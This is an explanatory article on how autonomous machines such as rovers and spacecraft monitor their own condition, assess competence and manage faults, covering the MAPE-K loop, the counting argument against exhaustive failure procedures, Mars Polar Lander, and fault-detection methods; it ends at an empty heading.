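# Self-assessment and self-management in autonomous machines facing failures and unexpected situations

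## What do self-monitoring, self-assessment and self-management mean?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle, spacecraft or software agent that chooses its own actions for long stretches without a human deciding each one. A motor may overheat, a program may hang, or the ground may be softer than the map showed. Designers cannot write a procedure for every such problem, so they have tried to give the machine some of the work that human operators used to do. In self-monitoring, the machine collects data on its own condition and compares them with what its software predicted. In self-assessment, it estimates whether it can still do its task. In self-management, it changes its configuration, plan or goals accordingly. Research on these abilities developed in spacecraft engineering, the administration of large computer systems and robotics, and researchers in each field use their own terms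 for much the same things.

A lunar rover can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Unifying System Health Management and Automated Decision Making* (Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses one as its running example. The rover draws its power from solar panels and stores energy in a rechargeable battery.

### Fault and failure

A fault is an abnormal condition of a component or the software. A failure is the machine's inability to do what it was built or sent to do. Either can occur without the other.

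Suppose the rover has to climb a steep hill, which takes six hours of driving, and then collect data at the top for one hour. Sunlight will last for ten hours. Two hours into the climb, one of the drive motors has a fault and has reached 60 °C. Its normal temperature is 20 °C, and 80 °C brings a serious risk of permanent damage. Balaban and colleagues calculate that a rover that alternates two hours of driving with one hour of cooling still reaches the top after eight hours and finishes its work with an hour of light left, so there is no failure. They compare this with a rover that has the same fault but uses one program to manage the hardware and another to plan the route. The first program cools the motor, marks it as faulty and blocks uphill driving, so the second must turn the rover back before it can collect any data.

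A machine can also fail without a fault. For example, a rover in perfect order might set out across dark ground with 1,100 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery when the crossing needs 1,200 Wh. It would stop before reaching its charging point.

Computer scientists add a third term, error, between fault and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years. For example, a wrong line in the rover's code for dust storms does nothing until the first storm, and even then the error may never affect anything outside the program. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification demands but the specification described the job badly. This matters for unanticipated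 situations, those for which the designers wrote no specific response, because the specification is often wrong in such situations.

### Monitoring, assessing, managing

Self-monitoring yields facts such as "this motor is 40 degrees warmer than it should be". Whether a rover with that motor can get up a hill also depends on the slope, the remaining distance and the hours of light, and a motor that is too hot for a long climb may work well on flat ground. Self-assessment therefore always refers to a task. It estimates how well a machine can do that task under given conditions, which researchers call competence or proficiency.

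*Can you do this?* (2020), a paper on robots that talk with people about their own abilities, distinguishes self-assessment before, during and after a task. Beforehand, it helps a team decide which jobs the robot should take on. During the task, the robot uses it to tell its human partner about progress and departures from the plan. Afterwards, it helps explain what happened and what could go better next time.

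An estimate made before a task starts becomes outdated when the surroundings or the task change, or when other machines interfere. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes updating the estimate during the task. While the agent works, its software compares predictions with observations, which is monitoring. When the two diverge, the software runs a new assessment of its confidence in the task, using the same kind of method it would use before the start.

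Self-management is whatever the machine then changes without a human order. It may cool the motor, take another route or drop one of its scientific stops. Self-management does not always mean repair, and bringing every component back to normal can make the outcome worse, as a second example from Balaban and colleagues shows. The rover has 500 Wh in a battery that holds 1,500 Wh, and twelve hours of sunlight remain. It has to drive for four hours, carry out a two-hour scientific activity that it will have to repeat with probability one half, and drive for another four hours to the next charging point. Under a rule that restores the battery to its normal full charge, the rover charges for four hours before leaving. If it then has to repeat the activity, it makes the whole last drive in the dark with a heater running and ends up 300 Wh short. If it had left at once with its battery one third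 full, it would have arrived with 300 Wh left.

### States, actions and policies

Engineers often describe such choices in the notation of decision making under uncertainty. In another example, the rover is at a waypoint with 1,100 Wh and has to get round a large crater, without sunlight, to a place where it can recharge. It can go left or right, and each route has two segments of equal length. A segment takes 600 Wh on difficult ground and 300 Wh on moderate ground, and both segments of a route have the same kind of ground. The ground is difficult with probability 0.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right. But at the halfway point of the right-hand route, the rover can replace the second segment with a detour over easy ground, which always takes 400 Wh.

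A state is a description of the machine and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the decision needs. For this journey, position and battery charge are enough. An action is something the machine can do in a state, such as driving to the halfway point on the right. The result of an action is often uncertain, so a transition probability gives the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Driving to the right-hand halfway point leaves the rover with either 500 Wh or 800 Wh, each with probability 0.5. A reward is a number that the designers attach to taking an action in a state, high for what they want and negative for what they want to avoid. For the crater, they might subtract a point for every watt-hour used and many points for an empty battery.

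*S* is the set of all states and *A* is the set of all actions. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The state-action space is the set of all pairs of a state and an action. Its size is the main reason nobody can write out a procedure for each case.

A policy, π(*s*), is a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas a plan fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. In the crater example, this difference determines which route the rover should take. The left-hand route offers no choices after the start, and its expected energy use is 0.4 × 1,200 + 0.6 × 600 = 840 Wh. On the right-hand route, a sensible policy takes the detour if the battery shows 500 Wh at the halfway point and drives straight on if it shows 800 Wh. The rover then uses either 1,000 Wh or 600 Wh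 in total, 800 Wh on average, so the right-hand route is better. Balaban and colleagues compare this with a forecast that treats the later choice as a coin toss. That forecast gives 875 Wh for the right-hand route, so the rover would go left, where it would use 1,200 Wh and be stranded if the ground were difficult.

This assumes that the rover's software has access to the true state, but usually it has only sensor readings. Suppose the 60 °C reading on the hill could come from extra friction in the motor or from a broken thermometer. The software can then hold a belief, *b*, which is a probability distribution over states, such as 0.8 for friction and 0.2 for the thermometer. It updates this belief after each new reading using an observation model, *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), which gives the probability of each possible reading *o* after an action *a* has led to a state *s′*. A policy now assigns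 actions to beliefs, π(*b*), and one useful action may be to gather more information before doing anything drastic.

### Once round the MAPE-K loop

The standard description of self-management comes from IBM. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) calls it the MAPE-K loop, as most engineers do, after its parts: monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. The loop connects a managed element, the hardware or software that does the ordinary work, with an autonomic manager, a program that reads the element's sensors and changes the element through effectors.

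*The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a set of IBM slides (Telford, 2004), divides the manager's work among four parts. The monitor collects details and organises them into a situation that needs analysis. The analysis part determines whether something has to change. The planning part creates or selects a plan for the change, and the executing part carries it out. In Telford's example, a message arrives that an application has stopped, a stored policy covers that event, and the manager restarts the application.

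The machine has taken the right-hand route and reached the halfway point. Before departure, its software predicted that the first segment would use 450 Wh, the average of 300 and 600, and leave 650 Wh in the battery. The monitor now measures only 500 Wh and reports the discrepancy.

In self-assessment, the rover works out what the discrepancy means for its task. An energy use of 600 Wh is consistent with difficult ground. The next segment has the same kind of ground and will use another 600 Wh, which is more than the battery holds, so the rover cannot reach its goal by driving straight on.

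The planning part compares the alternatives and finds that the detour works, because it uses 400 Wh and leaves 100 Wh. The executing part sends the drive commands, and the loop begins again with a new prediction that 300 Wh will remain halfway through the detour. If the battery shows 250 Wh there, it still has enough for the second half, which needs 200 Wh. If it shows 150 Wh, the charge is too low, and the manager has to look for a different kind of response.

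Every step of the loop relies on its knowledge, which consists of the map, the energy needed to cross each type of ground, the battery's capacity and the goal. If a dragging brake had used the extra energy and the rover's models did not cover dragging brakes, the monitor would still read 500 Wh. The analysis would again be that the ground was difficult, and the rover would set off on a detour whose actual energy use nobody had calculated. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) argue in *Autonomics* that such control loops are not enough by themselves for a machine that has to function correctly in arbitrary open environments. They say the machine also needs a function that adjusts its goals and ways of planning over time, through learning and reasoning.

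### From alarms to machines that judge their own competence

Human operators originally did all of this work. Balaban and colleagues describe how engineers first relieved them with red-line alarms, which go off when a sensor value crosses a set threshold, and then with automatic responses to some emergencies. A spacecraft's safe mode is one such response. It is a simple, prepared fallback that covers many faults and protects the craft until the emergency is over, however much the mission suffers. Diagnostic programs followed and grew into a branch of artificial intelligence. The Remote Agent Experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe combined one with an automated planner, but practical systems that integrate the two have remained rare.

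Spacecraft engineers wanted machines that could manage themselves because a radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. In computer administration, the motive was complexity. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech in March 2001. He named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. That October, IBM published a manifesto about software with tens of millions of lines of code that only skilled people could install, tune and maintain.

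Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, turned the idea into a research programme. Computers were to configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves, given only high-level goals by their administrators. In their example of healing, an accounting system installs an upgrade, tests find faulty output within minutes, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files to identify the new module that caused the fault and sends a report to a human developer, who repairs it. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would at first only collect information, later suggest courses of action, and take over low-level decisions as people came to trust them. A year later, Telford placed most customers at the stage where people still had to write settings and scripts.

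Autonomic computing was not entirely new, and critics called it hype or a new label for older work on interacting software agents. In their survey, Huebscher and McCann list two earlier projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. One, from 1997, developed soldiers' radios that find new routes for messages as the soldiers move. The other, from 2000, built probes and gauges into large programs so that an adaptation engine could respond to what they measured. Huebscher and McCann acknowledge that autonomic computing draws on earlier work, but defend it as a robust application of that work to managing computers. They treat "autonomic", "self-managing" and "self-adaptive" as interchangeable.

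In *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bellman, Landauer and colleagues (2020) use the more ambitious term "self-aware" for machines that build and use knowledge of their own state, situation, behaviour and goals. They want devices as different as a Mars rover and an insulin pump to be able to do this. The term comes from psychology, but they use it to mean a set of technical properties, above all explicit models of the machine's own components and capabilities that the machine can reason and learn about while it runs.

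Roboticists have meanwhile concentrated on competence. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, proposed a common framework for measuring how well robots assess their own proficiency and convey it to the people who work with them. The latest step is to have the assessment done by an agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. In *iAm.md* (2026), such an agent writes and revises the code for a robot's task with the help of a document about that robot. With the document, the agent completed the task in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the agent had not finished when its 110 minutes ran out, and all 19 of its grasp attempts failed. The comparison reports only one outcome for each condition, so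 it shows that the method can work but gives little idea of how often it will.

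## Why can designers not write a procedure for every failure?

Engineers can list what may go wrong with a simple machine and write down what to do in each case. Summers Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, gives the example of a grocery store conveyor belt, which has two states and one sensor that switches between them. A safety analysis also has to cover the moving parts that could break, but there are few of these. As a machine becomes more autonomous, the number of possible actions and situations grows very quickly, and Summers Stay concludes that nobody can consider them all beforehand.

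Designers cannot write a procedure for every failure because known faults combine in too many ways, and because some events involve things that the machine's models do not contain.

### Counting the conditions

A machine might have 50 components, each of which either works or has failed in one of two ways. A valve, for example, may be stuck open or stuck closed. This machine has 50 × 2 = 100 possible single faults. Two faults can occur together in 4,900 ways, because there are 1,225 pairs of components and four combinations of failures for each pair. Three can occur together in 156,800 ways, because there are 19,600 groups of three components and eight combinations for each group. With three possible conditions for each component, the whole machine can be in 3⁵⁰ conditions, or about 7 × 10²³, and a program that wrote a million procedures a second would need about 23 billion years to write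 one for each.

The order of the faults also matters, because recovering from one can use up what is needed to recover from the next. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes the main engines of Cassini, a probe built to orbit Saturn. Some of the valves that control the flow of propellant to these engines can change state only once. If the probe has already fired one of these valves to work around an earlier fault, it has fewer ways to work around the next. Three faults can occur in six orders, so the 156,800 triple faults become 940,800 sequences. If one component fails permanently in each year of a seven-year mission, there are about 6 × 10¹³ possible sequences.

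The same fault may need different responses at different times. According to NASA guidance, the main purpose of fault protection during a critical period is to complete the critical event, whereas at other times a spacecraft mainly has to survive for a reasonable period after the fault, typically two weeks. If a mission has ten phases and the right response depends on the phase in which each fault occurred, the 4,900 double faults become 490,000 cases. If the designers also distinguish twenty kinds of surroundings, the total rises to 9.8 million.

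Designers must also choose what the machine should do in each of these cases. If it has 40 possible commands, every state has 40 entries in the state-action space. A recovery usually takes several commands, and there are about 100 million possible five-command sequences.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Williams and Nayak used this argument to justify Livingstone, a program that diagnoses faults in a spacecraft and reconfigures it during flight. They wrote that a spacecraft could face far too many failure scenarios over its lifetime for engineers to list them in software before launch. Williams, Ingham and colleagues (2003) repeated the argument in *Model-Based Programming of Intelligent Embedded Systems and Robotic Space Explorers* and illustrated it with a lost spacecraft.

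Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and the software was meant to turn off the engine when they gave a signal. According to the leading hypothesis, the legs unfolded during the descent with enough force to produce a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the lander began to check for touchdown at a height of about 40 metres, it read the stored signal, shut down its engine and fell to the ground. Williams and colleagues point out that a human pilot who got a touchdown signal just after reading a height of 40 metres would suspect the sensor and keep the engine running while looking for more information.

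From this they conclude that the possible failures and their interactions with the software are too numerous for programmers to list and encode correctly in a traditional programming language. They add that billion-dollar missions such as the Galileo probe to Jupiter had large teams of software developers and many operators on the ground to deal with unforeseen problems, while the small software team of a cheap mission could not think through all the interactions.

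The case is good evidence that competent engineers overlook interactions, but weaker evidence that the number of procedures needed was too large for them. If the hypothesis is right, one extra rule would have saved the lander, such as ignoring a touchdown signal while the altimeter still shows 40 metres. The designers needed only that rule, not 10²³ procedures, but had not thought of it. Williams and colleagues want the machine to derive such a rule itself from a model of its hardware, so that engineers do not have to foresee the need for it. The machine can do this only if someone has included the relation between leg sensors and height in the model.

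### Events missing from the model

All the numbers so far start from a complete list of components and of the ways in which they fail. In practice, the list itself has gaps. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, ask whether the engineer of a driverless car or a hospital delivery robot can predict everything it may encounter. They give five reasons why not:

- People will invent new objects and systems after the machine is in use, and its owners may not install updates that deal with them.
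- Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on other safeguards such as help from people nearby.
- Manufacturers sell successful machines all over the world, including in places that the developers did not know or consider.
- The surroundings contain many people, machines and changing conditions, and no testing tool can analyse the exponentially many combinations.
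- Criminals, hackers or foreign powers may attack the machine, and they will look for the weaknesses that its developers did not prepare for.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The exponential number of combinations repeats the counting argument. Designers choose to leave out unlikely events, and could include them with a larger budget. New inventions, unfamiliar places and attacks support a stronger conclusion, because they can expose the machine to something its developers had no concept of when they built it.

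Marron and colleagues define the unexpected using an ontology, a catalogue of the kinds of things that exist in some domain. An object, event or state is unexpected for a system that has no representation of its kind, as a tsunami would be for a car without one. It is also unexpected if the system has a representation but cannot connect it with what it has encountered, as when a car that has a category for pedestrians fails to recognise a person in a carnival costume. Marron and colleagues hold that every information system is liable to this sort of "ontological deficit" because it is an artefact.

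A combination of failures that has no written procedure is a different problem from an event that the machine's models do not cover. Suppose a rover has an overheating drive motor and dust on half of its solar panels. Nobody has written a procedure for the two together, but the rover's models include how the heat limits driving and how the dust limits charging. Its software can therefore calculate how far the rover will get, and the only difficulty is the amount of calculation.

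The dragging brake on the way round the crater is an unmodelled event. Because the rover's models do not include brakes, its software attributes the extra energy use to difficult ground, and the measurement raises the probability of this false explanation from one half to 1. A faster computer would reach the same wrong result sooner, because it can only search the values of variables in the model, and the brake is not one of them. New information would help, for instance from a test of the wheels or from an engineer who extends the model.

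More computing power helps with combinations, but less than one might expect if the aim is a complete table. Each component added to the 50-component machine triples the number of conditions, so a computer a thousand times faster could prepare a table for only about six more components in the same time. Calculating a response only when the machine needs one brings a larger gain.

The two problems are not completely separate, because designers can allow for behaviour that they cannot describe. Williams and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft with two engines and a camera. Besides its normal modes, each engine has a "failed" mode, in which the model does not restrict the engine's behaviour. This mode is therefore consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour that no engine has ever shown. The software can then conclude that engine A has failed in some way and start engine B.

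This works because the model already contains the engine and a substitute for it. Contaminated fuel would be a harder case, since switching engines would not help. The simplified model also has no tanks, so the software would have to explain the problem as two separate engine failures. The model gives each failure a probability of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 for both.

### Many faults, few responses

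By the counting argument, nobody can list all the situations, but designers can still list responses, since one response may serve thousands of situations. For example, Benowitz (2014), in *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*, reports that the software of NASA's Curiosity rover has more than 1,000 monitors, which check for signs of trouble, but only 39 responses. The broadest response is safe mode, which leaves the diagnosis of complex faults to people on the ground. Morgan (2005) describes safe mode as standard on most spacecraft of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that built Curiosity.

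General responses can even cover some events that designers did not model. Marron and colleagues propose rules with abstract terms, such as slowing down when the machine cannot understand what is happening. Separate definitions specify which sensor data count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for a particular machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once. Such rules can cover unforeseen events only if the machine detects that it does not understand them. The rover with the dragging brake would not detect this, because its software has an explanation that fits the data perfectly.

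Most of the 7 × 10²³ conditions are also so unlikely that no machine will ever be in them. Suppose that each of the 50 components has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission, independently of the others. About 60 per cent of missions will then have no fault, 31 per cent will have one and 8 per cent will have two. A set of 5,000 procedures, one for each possible fault and each possible pair of faults, would cover all but 1.4 per cent of missions.

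JPL's 2025 research poster *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* notes that engineers traditionally design systems for detecting and handling faults to tolerate only a single fault, even though a spacecraft's spare components would in many cases allow it to survive several.

The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate and on the assumption that faults are unrelated. If each component has a 10 per cent chance of failing, as it might on a long mission with ageing parts, the same 5,000 procedures are enough for only 11 per cent of missions. Faults may also share a cause, such as a power surge that damages several instruments at once, and multiple faults are then much more common than they would be if components failed independently. Williams and Nayak were writing about this kind of long mission, in which a probe spends years in a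 harsh environment and has to keep working around earlier failures.

Designers can also shorten the list by treating parts of the machine separately. The NASA guidance assigns every automatic protection either to a single subsystem or to the spacecraft as a whole. If the 50 components form five independent groups of ten, each group has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conditions, and the list needs about 295,000 entries instead of 7 × 10²³. If all 50 components are independent, 100 procedures are enough.

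Designers cannot handle each part's failures separately when the parts affect one another. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because a disturbance in its legs caused the software to shut down its engine. Two components that share a battery are also not independent, even if they have nothing else in common.

Short lists also have a drawback. A response that covers many faults has to suit the worst of them, so it is often more drastic than the actual fault requires. According to the JPL poster, a spacecraft that enters safe mode unnecessarily gets less of its mission done. During an orbital insertion, a general order to stop and wait could lose the mission. Balaban and colleagues described a milder case, in which a rover gives up a climb it could have finished because a rule blocks uphill driving whenever a motor is faulty.

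Designers who want more exact responses soon face a large number of cases again. In *Enabling Self-Management by Using Model-Based Design Space Exploration*, Saxena, Dubey and colleagues note that the number of valid configurations of a system can grow exponentially with the number of its components. In their example, the motion controller of an intelligent wheelchair can use either of two sensors and either of two control programs. The less precise sensor works with only one of the programs, so there are three valid configurations. A system with twenty functions and two ways to perform each could have up to about a million configurations. A list of responses is therefore practical only if the responses are coarse or if someone has found a regularity that lets many situations share the same precise response.

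### Looking up a response or working it out

In 1989, computer scientists argued in *AI Magazine* about how much such regularities can achieve. Marcel Schoppers had proposed equipping robots with a "universal plan", which gives an action for every situation the robot could be in, so that it never has to stop to plan. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied that such a plan would be too large to store, and gave a proof.

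The robot in his proof has *n* sensors, each with a yes-or-no reading. If the sensors are independent, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, a universal plan must specify that choice for every situation, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. Three sensors already give 8 situations and 256 plans.

Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store these plans. Each gate in a circuit combines two input signals into one output in one of 16 ways. A circuit with *g* gates has 2*g* + 1 places to connect a wire, and each wire can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors, so there are at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) circuits. To have a different circuit for every plan, *g* must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. By this formula, a typical plan needs at least about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and 12 trillion for 50.

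The argument's weak point is the word "typical". Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that the proof concerns arbitrary functions, for which knowing the answer for one situation doesn't help you predict the answer for the next. The same reasoning would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels would also need an exponentially large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit.

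Chapman supported this with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg had used the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations. Blockhead copies any stack of lettered blocks, and Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. It finds the bottom block of the model stack, looks for another block with the same letter, moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, puts it in place and goes on to the next letter. The action is the same whichever blocks are on top, so it applies to an enormous number of arrangements. The circuit that selects the actions has 152 gates and works correctly in every arrangement.

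These 152 gates do not include the visual system, which finds blocks and keeps track of marked places. Chapman simplified it by giving it direct access to the data of the simulated blocks. The marked places also serve as a memory, which Ginsberg's universal plans lack. Even so, Blockhead is a counterexample to any argument that rests on the number of situations alone, though it does not show that the faults of a spacecraft are as orderly as a pile of blocks. Engineers have to find that out for each machine, and the faults do not follow the expected order where engineers have overlooked interactions.

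Jonsson and Backstrom (1996) later proved a more precise limit in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. For some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and complete unless a widely held conjecture in the theory of computation is false. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It is complete if following it always leads to the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The problems in their proof require the robot to make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. A small, fast and complete plan would therefore solve a class of logical puzzles for which most researchers don't expect to find a quick general method.

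Designers can avoid the difficulty by accepting either a very large procedure or a slow one. They can store the best next step for every state in a table. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe the world, the machine finds the right entry by checking those 50 facts, but the table has about 10¹⁵ entries. Or they can install a short planning program that works out the next step each time, which needs little memory but may take a very long time. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how hard an actual machine's problems are.

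Designers can combine stored reactions with planning during operation, and the two sides in the 1989 debate held similar views on this. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defended storing reactions for classes of situations, which uses more memory to gain speed. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguished plans that cover every situation from stored plans that cover only some. Ginsberg had already made clear that he did not consider it impractical to plan for all reasonably likely contingencies. But the machine must be able to plan again when something less likely happens, or its abilities remain limited by what its designers decided beforehand.

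Planning on the spot is feasible because the machine only has to deal with the situation it is in. Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components averaging 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 possible diagnoses and between 4 and 20 possible recoveries. It needed so few because it tries likely candidates first, and each contradiction it finds excludes many others. On a workstation of the time, diagnosis took at most 5.5 seconds and recovery at most 6.1 seconds.

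The simulated mission was based on entering Saturn's orbit despite any single failure, the case where prepared responses are most practical. But in the demonstration, the craft entered orbit within its one-hour window despite half a dozen or more failures, including unanticipated bugs in the simulator.

A delay of a few seconds does little harm when there is an hour to spare, but a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel about 350 metres in the time the slowest diagnosis and recovery took together. Computers have become much faster since 1996, but the models have grown too. Lindsey and Pecheur note in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* that the enormous number of possible situations also makes such software hard to test. Saxena and colleagues warn that a new search after every fault can be too slow for machines that must reconfigure themselves quickly and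 often. In their architecture, the machine first reacts with a prepared "reflex". It searches for a new configuration of the whole system if no suitable reflex exists or if several reflexes have left it working poorly.

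## How does a machine notice that something is wrong?

The software must detect a problem before it can trigger a stored reflex or search for a new configuration. It detects problems by comparing a signal with a standard, which can be a limit an engineer chose, a model's prediction, a second sensor's reading, the usual effect of an action, or past data. Each kind of comparison requires different knowledge in advance and misses different faults.

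### Limits and predictions

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a fixed limit. Balaban and colleagues describe a crewed rocket in which the pressure in a fuel tank starts rising quickly during ascent. The launch abort system reacts when the pressure, or its rate of increase, exceeds a preset limit. Calculating whether the tank will burst in 10 or in 12 seconds would hardly change the response.

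To set a limit, designers must know which quantity to measure and where safe operation ends. A fault triggers no alarm if every reading stays within its limits. With a limit of 80 °C, the lunar rover's faulty drive motor triggers no alarm at 60 °C, although it is 40 degrees warmer than normal. A limit of 50 °C would catch the fault, but it might also cause false alarms when the rover climbs a steep hill in full sunlight.

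The harm a wrong decision can do depends on the situation. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, uses the example of a car's airbag. An airbag that fails to open is dangerous only in a collision. If it opens without a crash while a person is driving, the shock and distraction can make the driver lose control, but if the car is driving itself, only the shock matters. Designers would have to work through many such combinations of situations and hazards, and Gleirscher notes that the resulting risk model often labels only some states as safe or dangerous. Designers can allow the machine to enter the unlabelled states until they find a danger there, or forbid those states until they have shown them to be acceptable. Gleirscher's framework takes the permissive approach because the strict one can treat every state as unsafe.

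A model lets the limit for a reading change with the circumstances. The software predicts each reading from the machine's last known state and its commands, then subtracts the prediction from the measurement to get a residual. If the model predicts 58 °C for a motor on a steep slope, a reading of 60 °C is unremarkable. On flat ground in the shade, where the model predicts 22 °C, the same reading leaves a residual of 38 degrees. The metacognitive loop, a general scheme for recovering from surprises, also starts by comparing expectation with outcome.

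Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy. A common choice is to raise an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations of the noise from zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of healthy readings still fall outside this range, or about 233 false alarms a day at one reading per second. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but hides small faults.

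The method also depends on an accurate model. When the rover drove towards the crater's halfway point, its software predicted that it would use 450 Wh, the average for moderate and difficult ground. Suppose the ground was moderate, which should take 300 Wh, but a dragging brake added 150 Wh. The rover would then use exactly the predicted 450 Wh, so the residual would be zero despite the fault.

### Sensors that contradict each other

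A second sensor can take the place of the model. Two thermometers on the same motor should show nearly the same temperature, so a large difference means that at least one is wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Comparing two thermometers does not show which is wrong, but with three, the software can use the readings that agree. If each thermometer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three are wrong at once in about 0.03 per cent of readings.

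It is hard to make sensors fail independently. Three thermometers of the same make, on the same power supply, may fail together and give the same wrong reading. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to do so. The altimeter check that could have saved Mars Polar Lander would have compared sensors of this kind.

*ActFovea* (2026) applies a similar check to a robot arm. It tests whether the movement in the camera images is consistent with the joint sensors and the commands the arm has just carried out. If the joint sensors register movement but the picture stays the same, the robot is working from old images. When the researchers replayed frozen images, the system brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial. With delayed images, it raised the task completion rate by 9.8 percentage points, partly because it can correct some disturbances and continue. Such a check requires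 knowing how the robot's joints and camera move relative to each other. It misses any disturbance that leaves the signals consistent, such as when the arm moves as commanded but towards the wrong object.

### Actions that stop working

A machine can also record whether its actions have their intended effects. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose this for agents that choose among plans according to their beliefs and goals. For each action, the agent keeps a description of the conditions that must hold before the action starts and the changes it should bring about, including limits on time and energy. While the action runs, the software compares the actual changes with the expected ones.

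In one example, a Mars rover drives between waypoints to collect and analyse a rock sample. If a drive exceeds its time limit, the software marks it as failed. A single failure may be an accident, so the rover tries again. An action that keeps failing goes from "Functional" to "Suspect" and finally to "Deprecated", and the rover must then replace it, for example with a different route.

This method needs no model of the motors or the ground, because it only compares intended and actual effects. It can therefore detect a dragging brake that nobody included in the rover's models, if the brake delays the rover or makes it use too much energy. The record does not show the cause of a failure, or side effects missing from the action's description. It also takes several failures to build up, so it cannot help if the first one destroys the machine. Assumption-alignment tracking, a method for judging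 competence, also checks the assumptions on which the robot's decision-making depends.

Stringer and colleagues present a research plan and report no experiment. They do not specify how many failures make an action suspect, though even a healthy machine will sometimes fail several times in a row. If each of a healthy rover's drives has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all three drives in a sequence of three will fail about once in 8,000 sequences. Failures with a common cause, such as a dust storm, will produce such runs much more often. The proposal also assumes that every report the agent receives is correct, so a broken position sensor could lead the agent to abandon an action that works.

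### Inputs unlike the training data

When no one can list limits or expected effects, a program can learn from examples what normal data look like and flag anything else. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One widely used method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. Engineers fill one with random numbers and leave it unchanged, then train the other to reproduce its outputs on data from normal operation. The two networks' outputs then differ more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so the size of the difference serves as a score of novelty.

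To detect unfamiliar situations, engineers need a good collection of data from normal operation but no list of faults. However, unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate failure. A robot may handle a cup of a new colour without difficulty but drop one it has picked up a thousand times.

Learning only from normal examples also has a mathematical limit, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call the task of separating normal from abnormal inputs learnable if some method, given enough normal examples, comes as close as desired to the best available detector in every case under consideration. No method can do this when normal and abnormal inputs may overlap and nothing restricts what the abnormal ones look like.

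Readings from healthy motors alone, however many there are, cannot determine the best temperature limit for detecting faults. Suppose that a healthy motor's temperature is spread evenly between 20 and 60 °C, and that half of all readings in service come from a faulty motor. If the faulty readings lie between 80 and 100 °C, a limit of 60 °C separates the two groups perfectly. If they lie between 50 and 60 °C, the best limit is 50 °C, which catches every faulty reading but wrongly flags a quarter of the healthy ones, or 12.5 per cent of all readings. A program trained only on healthy readings has the same data in both cases, so it must choose the same limit. If it chooses 50 °C, it misclassifies 12.5 per cent of readings in the first case, where it could have made no errors. If it chooses 60 °C, it misses every faulty reading in the second case and is wrong half the time.

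Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for cases where normal and abnormal inputs never overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the program chooses from a family of detectors of limited complexity, then under mild conditions no method succeeds against every possible kind of abnormal input. The task becomes learnable if, for example, there is no overlap, the possible inputs are finite, and the family of detectors is rich enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions, so this is little practical help by itself. The theorems rule out a detector that learns from normal data alone and comes close to the best possible for any novelty, but they allow one that works well for a particular robot and the kinds of novelty it is likely to meet.

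### Watching a learned policy

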